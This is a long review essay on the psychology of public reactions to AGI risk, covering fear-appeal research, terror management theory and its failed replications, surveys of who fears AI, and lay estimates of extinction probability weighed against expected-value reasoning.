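Researchers have mostly tested fear appeals on health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 participants and found that people who saw the more frightening message moved towards its advice by an average of d = 0.29, a fairly small effect. The effect was 0.43 for messages that told people they could carry out the advice or that it would work, and 0.21 for messages that did neither.

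These results support a mild version of Witte's claim but not the strong one. Messages without any reassurance worked less well, but they still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples where they could compare the two, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, without the collapse in effectiveness that one might expect beyond a critical point.

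*Threatening communication* supports Witte more strongly, but from much less data. It included only six experiments, those that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). The two analyses may differ because frightening messages can change the opinions of people who feel powerless but not their behaviour, although Tannenbaum and colleagues got similar results when they analysed behaviour alone.

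Later research has done little to settle this. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals affected attitudes and information-seeking more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

AGI is also very different from vaccination. Most of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis were university students, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Researchers usually measured the effect on the same day that people received the message. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once than something they must keep doing (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). If this carries over to AGI, a warning may be more likely to get people to sign a petition than to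 campaign for years.

### Compensatory control and system justification

Some theories predict that powerless people will become calmer. Compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008, holds that people find a random world frightening, so when they feel they lack control, they take comfort in believing that something else has it, such as God or the government. In some of the experiments, participants who recalled an event they couldn't control then expressed stronger belief in a controlling God or more support for their government. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the test of religious belief in the Netherlands and the United States and found no effect, which weakened the evidence for that part of the theory.

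In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, the idea that people want to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, even ones that disadvantage them. Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, María Jimenez and Jost gave people different information about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win. Supporters of either party liked a candidate more when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. By analogy, people who hear that AGI is inevitable may start to see it as desirable.

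In 2012 Steven Shepherd and Kay combined these ideas in five studies of energy, environmental and economic issues. People who felt they didn't understand an issue felt more dependent on the government. They then trusted it more and were keener to avoid learning about the issue, especially if the news was bad. The same might happen with AGI, which is at least as hard to understand as the economy. A person could reason that the experts must have the problem under control, and then avoid any article suggesting that they don't.

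This differs from fear control, although both could lead someone to skip the article. The person managing their fear still sees a danger that nobody can stop, whereas the person who trusts the authorities thinks somebody is stopping it. The theory also depends on an authority that people can believe in, so it explains less about someone who distrusts both their government and the AI companies. For AGI, "the way things are" could mean either a world that people still run, in which case defending it means opposing AGI, or the current race to build AGI.

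### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. It holds that people manage the terror of knowing they will die through their self-esteem and their cultural worldview, the shared beliefs that make life seem meaningful. Belonging to a religion or a nation, for example, can let someone feel part of something that will outlast them. The theory predicts that reminders of death will make people defend these beliefs more strongly.

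In the standard experiment, some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Others write about a topic such as dental pain. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone reads an essay criticising their country and rates its author. Those who wrote about death are expected to rate the critic more harshly. The experiment includes a delay because people are thought to push thoughts of death away at first and defend their worldview only later.

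Trippenbach and colleagues used the theory to explain why warnings of extinction fail. They argued that a claim as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then triggers these defences, so most people dismiss it. They also suggested that people already active in AI safety are unusual, and that much of the population might be incapable of engaging with the subject.

Even if the theory is right, the argument has a gap. The standard experiment tests whether people judge an essay about their country more harshly, not whether they reject the warning that reminded them of death. Defending one's worldview also doesn't always mean dismissing the danger. An engineer with great faith in technology might become more confident that AI will turn out well, while someone who distrusts large companies might become more hostile to the ones building it. People's initial tendency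 to push away thoughts of death fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument better, but it is supposed to last only minutes.

### Whether the theory's results replicate

Early reviews of the theory were favourable. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, cite one that pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and their predicted effects. But journals prefer positive results, and many of the experiments were very small. *Are we truly special and unique* reports a failed attempt in Spain to repeat a classic experiment. It also reanalyses the same review and concludes that the review may have overestimated the effect. Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, called for large experiments with methods fixed in advance.

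The best-known large test is *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 US laboratories with more than 2,200 participants repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. The project was meant to test whether expert advice makes replications more successful (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019). About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the theory's researchers, and the others designed their own from the published description. Neither group found that writing about death made people defend their country more. The overall effect was a negligible 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

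The timing may have affected the result. The laboratories collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when ideas about America may have meant something different. At least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. But Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalysed the results under many assumptions, including different rules about which laboratories to count, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. The experiments in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States, also failed to reproduce it.

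A later project was more successful, but it tested an earlier step in the theory. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) asked about 3,400 people across 22 laboratories in 11 countries to write about death or dental pain. Participants then made words from a set of letters or filled in gaps, so that "COFF_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially when they did the task straight away. This shows that a reminder of death brings death to mind, but the researchers did not test whether people then defend their beliefs.

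One of the experiments by Treger and colleagues comes closest to a warning of extinction. They asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending, 55 to write about their own death, and others to write about losing everyone close to them or about dental pain. They expected writing about the end of the world to provoke the same defences as writing about one's own death. But the people who wrote about it behaved much like those who wrote about dental pain, and even writing about one's own death had no clear effect. The average rating of the essay's author was 3.55 out of 7 in the death group and 3.56 in the other three groups combined. The groups were small and the researchers hadn't preregistered their plans, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. It also asked people to imagine the end of the world without telling them that experts thought it might happen.

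Fear appeals provide another test of the theory. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, 89 of the 248 samples had received a message that mentioned death, and none of the theory's three predictions about these messages held up. The closest was for messages that asked people to give up something they took pride in. Their average effect was −0.11 if they mentioned death and 0.48 if they did not, which is the direction the theory predicts. But only six samples received the kind that did not mention death, and the difference could be due to chance.

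Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about extinction warnings therefore has weak support. Such warnings probably do make people think of death, at least briefly, but the defences that are supposed to follow have not appeared in the large tests. People may still avoid talking about extinction because it is unpleasant, or because they can't do anything about it. These more ordinary explanations don't imply that most people can't take in the idea.

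### Looking foolish and protecting a career

People also look to others when deciding how to react. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where participants were filling in a questionnaire. When participants were alone, 75% reported it. When they sat with two people who had secretly agreed to ignore the smoke, only 10% did. Many of those who didn't report it said afterwards that they had decided it was steam or something else harmless. So the others' calm seems to have affected what participants believed about the smoke, as well as what they were willing to say.

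Igor Ivanov's post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* gives a similar example, an invented researcher called Ada who has prepared slides on existential risk for a conference. The speakers before her are confident and the audience seems reassured, so she skips the slides for fear of looking foolish. Afterwards she tells herself that the experts probably know better. The story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. If it is common, people who are privately worried could each conclude from the others' silence that nobody else is worried.

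Campaigners report this kind of pressure too. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes people laughing when the subject first came up at the White House. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development, so it has a reason to present its opponents as afraid or in denial. Clune's remark is one person's account of a particular time and profession.

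Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people need a justification that seems reasonable to them before they can believe what they want. They build one by searching their memory for supporting evidence and examining unwelcome evidence more critically. The debate about AGI leaves plenty of room for this, because there are respectable arguments on both sides and nobody can check the answer yet.

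Career interest is an obvious motive for playing down the risk. Another of Ivanov's characters manages an AI project that will pay for his family's house and his daughter's education, so he persuades himself that the technology will benefit everyone. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, who said it is hard to accept that something you have worked on for decades might be very dangerous, and that "I didn't want to think too much about it". Bengio later changed his mind, so the motive only delayed his concern. The effect is also hard to show in a survey. If AI engineers worry less than other people, the job may have made them complacent, or worried people may have chosen other jobs.

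Dislike of the people giving the warning can have a similar effect. Ivanov's software developer hears an emotional and overconfident campaigner, thinks of environmental activists who annoy him, and stops listening to the arguments. The campaigner's manner is a poor guide to whether AGI is dangerous, although being certain about a very uncertain question does give listeners a reason to doubt the campaigner's judgement.

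These pressures can also push people towards alarm. A person whose friends all expect a catastrophe may look naive for calling it unlikely, and someone paid by an organisation set up to prevent one has a career interest in the danger being real. Discussion among people who already agree also tends to make their views more extreme. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop reported that groups of high-school students with similar racial attitudes moved further in the direction they already leaned after talking together. The same could happen in a group chat of worried AI researchers or an office of enthusiasts at an AI company.

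PauseAI says people reject the danger because of fear, denial and discomfort, but if every objection counts as denial, no objection could show that the campaign was wrong. Ivanov avoids this problem by saying at the start that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most in their predictions about people who have heard a warning about AGI and feel unable to do anything about it. The table lists these predictions, with a result that would count against each.

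| Explanation | Worry | Attention and action | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended parallel process model | High if the person avoids the subject, low if they deny the danger | Low, until someone offers a response they believe in | A believable response makes no difference |
| Calculation that one person has little influence | Unchanged | Little action, but no avoidance of information | People turn down information that is free and interesting |
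| Compensatory control and system justification | Low | Low, with more trust in authorities or acceptance of AGI | People who feel powerless trust authorities less than others do |
| Terror management theory | Pushed away at first, with no clear prediction later | Stronger attachment to existing beliefs | Warnings of death have the same effect as other unpleasant messages |
| Social pressure | Higher in private than in public, or the reverse in a worried community | Changes when other people speak up | Private and public answers match |
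| Motivated reasoning | Depends on what the person stands to gain or lose | Depends on the same thing | People with opposite interests judge the evidence alike |

Several of these explanations could be right about different people, and their effects could cancel out in an average. Among people who believe outside forces control their lives, some might fear AI more because they feel exposed, and others less because they trust somebody else to deal with the problem. A near-zero correlation between locus of control and fear of AI could therefore mean either that a sense of control doesn't matter or that it affects people in opposite ways. Polls that ask how much control people feel they have over AI have the same problem, unless they also ask whom people trust and what they have done about their worry.

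## Surveys of which people fear advanced AI

Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,849 Arabic-speaking young adults for *From Locus of Control to Fear*. Those who were less tolerant of uncertainty were slightly more afraid of AI, but people's sense of control over their own lives was almost unrelated to their fear.

### Young adults in four Arab countries

The paper appeared in August 2026, but the answers date from July 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and the respondents may feel differently about AI now. The researchers sent an online form to a first group of people in Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Saudi Arabia, who passed it on to others they knew. The average age was 21, and 74% were women. Because people recruited their acquaintances, the sample does not reliably show how common fear of AI was in those countries. It is more useful for testing whether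 two traits go together, though perhaps only among people much like the respondents.

Each person filled in three short questionnaires. In the first, they rated their fear of four things, including "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions", from "not afraid" to "very afraid". The second was the 12-statement version of the intolerance of uncertainty scale, which measures prospective and inhibitory anxiety. Prospective anxiety is unease about what is coming, which leads people to plan ahead and look for information. Inhibitory anxiety is freezing up when a situation is unclear. The third measured locus of control with two internal statements, such as "I'm my own boss", and two external ones, such as "Fate often gets in the way of my plans".

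| Trait | Correlation with fear | Share of the variation in fear |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective anxiety | 0.24 | About 6% |
| Inhibitory anxiety | 0.20 | 4% |
| External locus of control | 0.11 | About 1% |
| Internal locus of control | 0.04 | About 0.2% |

Even the strongest of these links, the one with prospective anxiety, is weak. If the scores follow bell curves, about 58% of the more anxious half of participants would be more afraid of AI than the typical participant, compared with about 42% of the less anxious half. The link with internal control was small enough to be due to chance, even in a sample this large.

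Some people who hate uncertainty might avoid the subject of AI and so appear unconcerned in a survey. People with more inhibitory anxiety, who freeze in unclear situations, reported a little more fear, which is slight evidence against this. But people who can't bear to think about AI may have quit the survey partway through and be missing from the results.

The locus-of-control results are hard to interpret because the scale worked badly. Reliability measures how consistently the statements in a scale agree with each other, from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The external statements scored only 0.45 and the internal ones 0.62. One external statement blames fate and the other blames other people, which are the two beliefs that Hanna Levenson separated decades ago, so it isn't surprising that they don't agree well. An unreliable scale usually makes a correlation look weaker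 than it is. A standard formula estimates what a perfect measurement would have shown:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

The fear scale had a reliability of 0.77, so the corrected correlation between external control and fear is 0.11 / √(0.45 × 0.77), or about 0.19. That would still explain less than 4% of the variation in fear.

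Some of the reported numbers also don't fit the described method. Kerbage and colleagues describe scoring each of the four fear statements from 1 to 4, so the lowest possible total was 4. Yet the average total was 5.13, with a standard deviation of 2.98 and scores spread almost evenly on either side. That is impossible if no score is more than 1.13 points below the average. The figures do make sense if the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3. The correlations would be the same either way, because subtracting a point from every answer lowers everyone's total by the same amount.

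The locus-of-control scale has a more serious discrepancy. The paper labels 1 as "applies to me to a very great extent" and 5 as "does not apply to me at all". With these labels, a high score would mean rejecting the statement, which would reverse the direction of every locus-of-control result. The labels are probably a misprint, because the average internal score was 7.49 out of 10, and young people are more likely to agree than disagree that hard work will bring them success.

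### What the mediation analysis adds

Kerbage and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to examine whether locus of control might be linked to fear through prospective anxiety, a form of anxiety about uncertainty. This analysis estimates how much prospective anxiety rises with each extra point of internal control, and then how much fear rises with each extra point of prospective anxiety among people with the same internal control. The product of these two numbers is the indirect effect, and any remaining link between control and fear is the direct effect.

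In this survey, an extra point of internal control went with roughly half a point more prospective anxiety, and an extra point of prospective anxiety went with roughly a tenth of a point more fear. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.05 points of fear. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers drew 5,000 random samples from their data and recalculated the effect for each. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.03 to 0.07, so the effect is probably not zero.

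But the indirect effect of internal control on fear through prospective anxiety is tiny. The standard deviation of internal control was 1.97 points, so a person one standard deviation above average would have about 0.05 × 1.97, or 0.1 points, more fear by this route. That is 0.03 standard deviations of fear, about a sixth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The other three indirect effects were smaller still: 0.02 for external control through inhibitory anxiety, −0.01 for internal control through inhibitory anxiety, and indistinguishable from zero for external control through prospective anxiety.

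The paper's abstract nevertheless describes some of these links as strong, including one between internal control and lower inhibitory anxiety. The unadjusted correlation between those two was −0.04, and a clearer link appears only in the adjusted analysis, which seems to compare people with the same level of prospective anxiety.

Kerbage and colleagues suggest that people who feel in control read a lot about AI to prepare for it, then feel overwhelmed by what they learn. This is possible, but the survey didn't measure how much anyone read. The results could also arise if fear of AI made people more anxious about the future, or if a nervous temperament produced both. The researchers acknowledge that a cross-sectional survey can't distinguish these explanations. They suggest that anxiety management might be worth exploring for people who fear AI.

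### Anxious people in other surveys

Intolerance of uncertainty was more strongly linked to fear among Chinese students. In *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,176 master's and doctoral students at universities in central China. They found a correlation of 0.39 between intolerance of uncertainty and anxiety about AI, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in anxiety. Students with a high intolerance of uncertainty averaged 3.78 on a seven-point anxiety scale, compared with 2.39 for those with a low intolerance.

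The questions may partly explain why this result differs from Kerbage and colleagues'. Eight of the 21 statements about AI concerned learning about it, such as feeling anxious about taking a class, and six concerned losing work to it. A student who finds uncertainty distressing has good reason to worry about a thesis and a job market that AI is changing, whatever they think about extinction.

General stress could also explain some of the link, because it correlated with both anxiety about AI (0.40) and intolerance of uncertainty (0.61). Based on these figures, the correlation of 0.39 would fall to about 0.20 among students with equal stress. Li and colleagues also concluded that intolerance of uncertainty changes how other traits relate to AI anxiety, but the evidence for this became marginal when they used a stricter calculation of the margins of error.

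A Saudi survey reported far more dramatic results. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, recruited 300 people on social media between July and December 2023 and reported that 96% were anxious about death in connection with AI and 93% about meaninglessness. These figures are almost no evidence of how people feel about AI, because the survey used a general questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life, with the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" put in front of each statement. No second group answered the original version, so we can't know whether the added words changed anybody's answer. Nearly half of the participants said they weren't aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT.

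The counting also inflated the totals. The questionnaire has two or three statements on each theme, and a person seems to have counted as anxious if any one answer was anxious. For emptiness, 52% gave the anxious answer to one statement and 57% to the other, but the reported total was 79%. The "yes" and "no" columns may also have been swapped, since 82% of participants apparently answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". If so, 82% would know that life has meaning and only 10% would often think anxiously about death, which seems much more likely given that the researchers had excluded everyone with a mental health diagnosis. The swap is only a suspicion, but another of the paper's tables lists 211 people as married who are listed as single elsewhere, so a mislabelled column would not be surprising.

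In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked people in the United States whether they agreed with statements closer to AGI, including "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. People who were lonelier or higher in neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried and upset, had gloomier views of AI's effect on society. Those with better social lives, more agreeable personalities or more interest in technology were more hopeful.

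In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned some of them to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot before answering (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Guingrich and Graziano call the sample representative, but it may lean towards optimism. People who earn money from online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than most, and participants who were more comfortable with technology tended to be more hopeful about AI.

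The paper's title is also a little misleading, because people who agree with "I worry that AI will take over the world" are reporting a feeling, not estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

One simple explanation for all these links is that some people worry more about everything. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, offer some support for this. They used answers from 5,255 US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024, and applied latent class analysis, a method that assumes the population contains a few hidden groups and looks for the groups that best reproduce the pattern of answers. They settled on four:

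| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most harms, want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about nearly every harm |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned", often unsure about regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Least concerned, most excited about AI |

The Extreme Alarm group also thought that speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel were bigger problems where they lived than the least concerned group did. Rafe and colleagues explain this with the theory that people see all hazards through a shared cultural worldview, but a general tendency to worry, or a habit of picking the strongest answer on any form, would produce the same pattern. The method assumes that the groups account for all the links between people's answers, but some link remained in 26 of the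 36 pairs of questions, particularly among questions that used the same five-point scale. The researchers also had to use judgement to choose the number of groups, because the statistical fit kept improving up to seven, the most they tried.

### Using AI and having faith in science

People who judge new dangers by past experience might be reassured by their own harmless experiences with AI or by the good record of earlier technologies. None of the surveys described here tests this directly, but two come close.

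Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. Participants rated their concern about eight possible outcomes from 1 to 7, including realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information to influence an election, a robot recommending cancer treatment and robots becoming conscious. With other characteristics held constant, people who used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on average concern than people who did not. They also scored 0.86 points higher on a separate seven-point question about support for developing AI.

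Users were considerably more supportive of AI but only slightly less worried about it. This is equally consistent with a helpful chatbot reassuring people a little and with people who already like AI being the ones who try it. It also shows why support for AI is a poor measure of how worried people are. A nurse who uses a chatbot every day to write up her notes might want better chatbots and still be appalled by the idea of a robot treating her patients.

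Palm and colleagues also asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Each step towards faith in science on the seven-point scale went with 0.17 points less concern, so the most and least trusting people would differ by about one point. Each step towards agreeing that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI went with 0.22 points more concern. The second link is less informative than its size suggests, because a person who wants AI held back until scientists understand its problems has more or less already said they are concerned.

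Faith in science also stood out in a much larger comparison, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to the World Values Survey. The survey asks about religion, politics, family and much else, and fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. Of those who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. The researchers trained a computer model to predict this answer from 287 other pieces of information about each person. The strongest predictor was whether the person thought science and technology make the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors in every country at least some of the time.

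The question about science didn't predict very much by itself. Given one person who thought AI good and one who thought it bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without that question, it was right about 75% of the time, evidently because other answers contained much of the same information.

The pattern did not hold in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups, and this one had the lowest faith in science but the highest share of people who thought AI was good for humanity, at 66%. Within these countries, people with more faith in science were no more likely to approve of AI. Many people there had never heard of AI and gave no opinion, so the 66% may represent a better-informed minority in some places. But technology's past successes can't be the main reason these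 people approve of AI if they don't think that record is especially good.

People who trusted businesses, social media or other people in general tended to view AI more favourably. But after controlling for the other variables in the model, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with a less favourable view. This is the opposite of what we would expect from compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel powerless take comfort in trusting the authorities. The survey had no question about whether people thought their government had AI under control, so this is only a rough test of the theory.

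Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by their general values, leaving out their opinions of AI. The least favourable group, religious people with traditional views on family life, was 49% positive. The most favourable, secular people who valued private choice and had little confidence in institutions, was 62% positive. The differences between groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions, so people with similar values could easily disagree about AI.

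### Women, money and the sense that AI is imposed

Women are more worried than men in nearly all of these surveys. Kerbage and colleagues found a small gap among young adults, about 0.15 standard deviations, which was less than half the gap between Lebanon, the most fearful country, and Saudi Arabia, the least. After adjusting for AI use and faith in science, Palm and colleagues still found that women scored 0.27 points higher on concern, so neither factor can fully explain the difference. Rafe and colleagues found that men's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the largest group were about twice women's.

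The effect of age is less clear. In Rafe and colleagues' analysis, people aged 65 and over, compared with those aged 30 to 49, had about half the odds of being in the least concerned group and 30% lower odds of being in the most alarmed group. Older people were more likely to be in the middle, which an average would not show. Age, sex, income, race, education and politics together barely improved predictions of which group a person belonged to.

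Surveys disagree about whether poorer people worry more about AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and that people with lower incomes and women were substantially more concerned about its negative effects. But Palm and colleagues found that richer Americans were slightly more concerned after controlling for education, use of AI and other characteristics, and Rafe and colleagues found that richer people were slightly less likely to be in the least concerned group. The results may differ because the surveys asked about different harms. Poorer people might also be more worried mainly because they have less education or use AI less, which the American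 analyses took into account.

Trippenbach and colleagues preferred an explanation based on grievance. They argued that people who are doing well see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people who are struggling see it as one more thing making life less secure. Respondents described AI and technological change as something that happens to them. More thought that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind than thought they do (42% to 33%). These answers fit the explanation, but the researchers supported it by combining their survey with separate research showing that poorer people trust institutions less. They didn't show that the people who felt aggrieved were the ones who feared AI.

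Feeling powerless over AI differs from having an external locus of control. Kerbage and colleagues asked people about their lives in general, so a woman who feels in charge of her own life but powerless over AI would not add to the correlation between external control and fear, even if that powerlessness is what frightens her.

Feeling that AI is imposed also doesn't necessarily make people passive. The Seismic researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 pairs of opposing statements. They picked out five groups that combined concern about AI, or a feeling that it threatened their jobs, with a greater readiness to take civic action. One of the most promising was "Tech-Positive Urbanites", whom campaigners would miss if they assumed that only people who dislike technology would support regulation. Because the researchers were looking for people to mobilise, the five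 groups provide little evidence of how the rest of the public combines worry with action.

### How far these results apply to AGI

Hardly any of these surveys asked about AGI, and several asked mostly about harms that AI can already cause.

| Survey | What people were judging |
|---|---|
| Kerbage and colleagues | Autonomous robots and AI |
| Li and colleagues | Learning about AI, losing work to it, its misuse, humanlike machines |
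| Alkhalifah and colleagues | Death, fate and meaning, with a mention of AI added |
| Guingrich and Graziano | AI in general, including whether it will take over the world |
| Palm and colleagues | Eight outcomes of AI, one of them conscious robots |
| Flanders and Nungsari | Whether AI is good or bad for humanity |
| Rafe and colleagues | Bias, impersonation, privacy, false information, isolation, job losses |
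| Trippenbach and colleagues, on the Seismic survey | Mostly jobs, relationships and AI's overall benefit |

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) is the survey closest to the subject. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people define it. The researchers asked 159 US adults on Prolific how far they agreed with seven statements, including one expressing fear that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. The average response was 3.38 on a five-point scale, slightly on the fearful side of the midpoint.

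Coelho and colleagues found that people who like today's AI tend to fear the singularity less, with a correlation of −0.30. Opinions of today's AI therefore account for only about 9% of the variation in fear, which makes the surveys in the table that measured opinions of AI in general a weak substitute for surveys that ask about AGI.

Some patterns did carry over. Women were more afraid of the singularity than men. In a random pairing of one woman and one man from the sample, the woman would be more fearful about 64% of the time. People's use of AI had almost no correlation with their fear (−0.11), though with so few participants the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.26 and 0.05. This resembles Palm and colleagues' result, in which users were much more supportive of AI but only a little less concerned. People with programming skills were no less afraid of the singularity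 than others, although they expected its consequences to be slightly less bad.

Coelho and colleagues didn't measure intolerance of uncertainty, locus of control, loneliness or neuroticism. The evidence linking the first two to fear comes from questions about robots, jobs and AI in general. The nearest evidence on loneliness and neuroticism is Guingrich and Graziano's survey, but they linked these traits to people's overall view of AI's impact, and fear of a takeover was only one part of that view.

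## Studies of how likely and how important people think extinction is

Psychologists have measured both how likely people think human extinction is and how highly they would rank preventing it. They have mostly asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. All the participants came from websites that recruit people for online surveys, and the three non-experimental studies had only 143 to 251 people each, so the results are better evidence of how people's answers relate to each other than of what whole countries think.

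### Likely, but not likely enough

Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely they thought human extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be before governments and society should make preventing it their very highest priority.

| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance at which prevention should come first | 30% | 40% |
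| People whose threshold was above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

The gap between the American and Chinese estimates could be due to chance. A second American sample in 2024 also had a median of 5%. In the two American samples, the averages were 20% and 15%, much higher than the medians, because a minority gave very large numbers.

Most people therefore thought extinction was a real possibility but not likely enough to be the top priority. Yet when the researchers asked the same 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. Since 71% had set the threshold for making it the top priority above their own estimate of the risk, at least 34% must have given both answers (63 + 71 − 100). It is easy to agree with such a statement when it doesn't require giving up other priorities. The median respondent also thought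 the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. That is more than $10 trillion a year, several times what the world spends on its armed forces, so respondents were probably expressing strong approval rather than proposing a budget.

In the 2024 survey, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8. Healthcare came first with an average rank of 2.6, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction came sixth, at 5.3, ahead of transport and car crashes. The ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.7, the largest of any issue, whereas answers spread evenly from 1 to 8 would have given about 2.3. So a fair number of people must have ranked extinction at or near the top, many others at or near the bottom, and few in the middle.

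### What expected-value reasoning implies

Coleman and colleagues compared these answers with expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. By this standard, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts as saving 100 lives, so it is better than saving one life for certain.

There are about eight billion people, so a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Suppose one programme would cut that chance from 5% to 4.9%, and another would improve hospitals and certainly save a million lives. The extinction programme would save 0.1% of eight billion, or eight million expected lives, which is eight times as many. It would still match the hospital programme if it cut the chance by only one in 8,000. Counting people not yet born makes the extinction programme's advantage much larger. Bostrom has estimated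 that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives, in which case cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million expected lives.

Although a threshold of 30% looks absurdly high beside these numbers, someone who names it may doubt that making extinction the top priority would do much about a smaller risk. The expected value of an effort depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which the question about thresholds left out. A danger with a 50% chance deserves no money if nobody can reduce it, whereas one with a 0.1% chance may be well worth spending money on if a cheap law would remove it.

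People can also reject the standard itself. The extinction programme in the example has a 99.9% chance of making no difference, and a cautious person may prefer to save a million lives for certain. Many people think they owe more to those who are ill or poor today than to people who may never exist. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this preference closely. If the standard is applied without limit, a large enough promised benefit also outweighs every real need, however unlikely that benefit is. Some alternatives to the standard still favour preventing extinction, though. A strict precautionary principle, for example, can rank avoiding catastrophe above any amount of ordinary benefit without an estimate of its probability.

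Another objection concerns the probabilities. Mandel doubts that anyone can calculate expected values for technological risks to the whole species with more than low confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a particular problem with very small estimates. An expert's calculation gives the chance of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound, but the argument might be wrong:

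chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the sceptic's estimate. The same 1% chance of a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10%. Expected-value calculations about extinction often rest on tiny probabilities, which are the least trustworthy kind, but allowing for flaws in a sceptic's argument usually raises the estimated danger.

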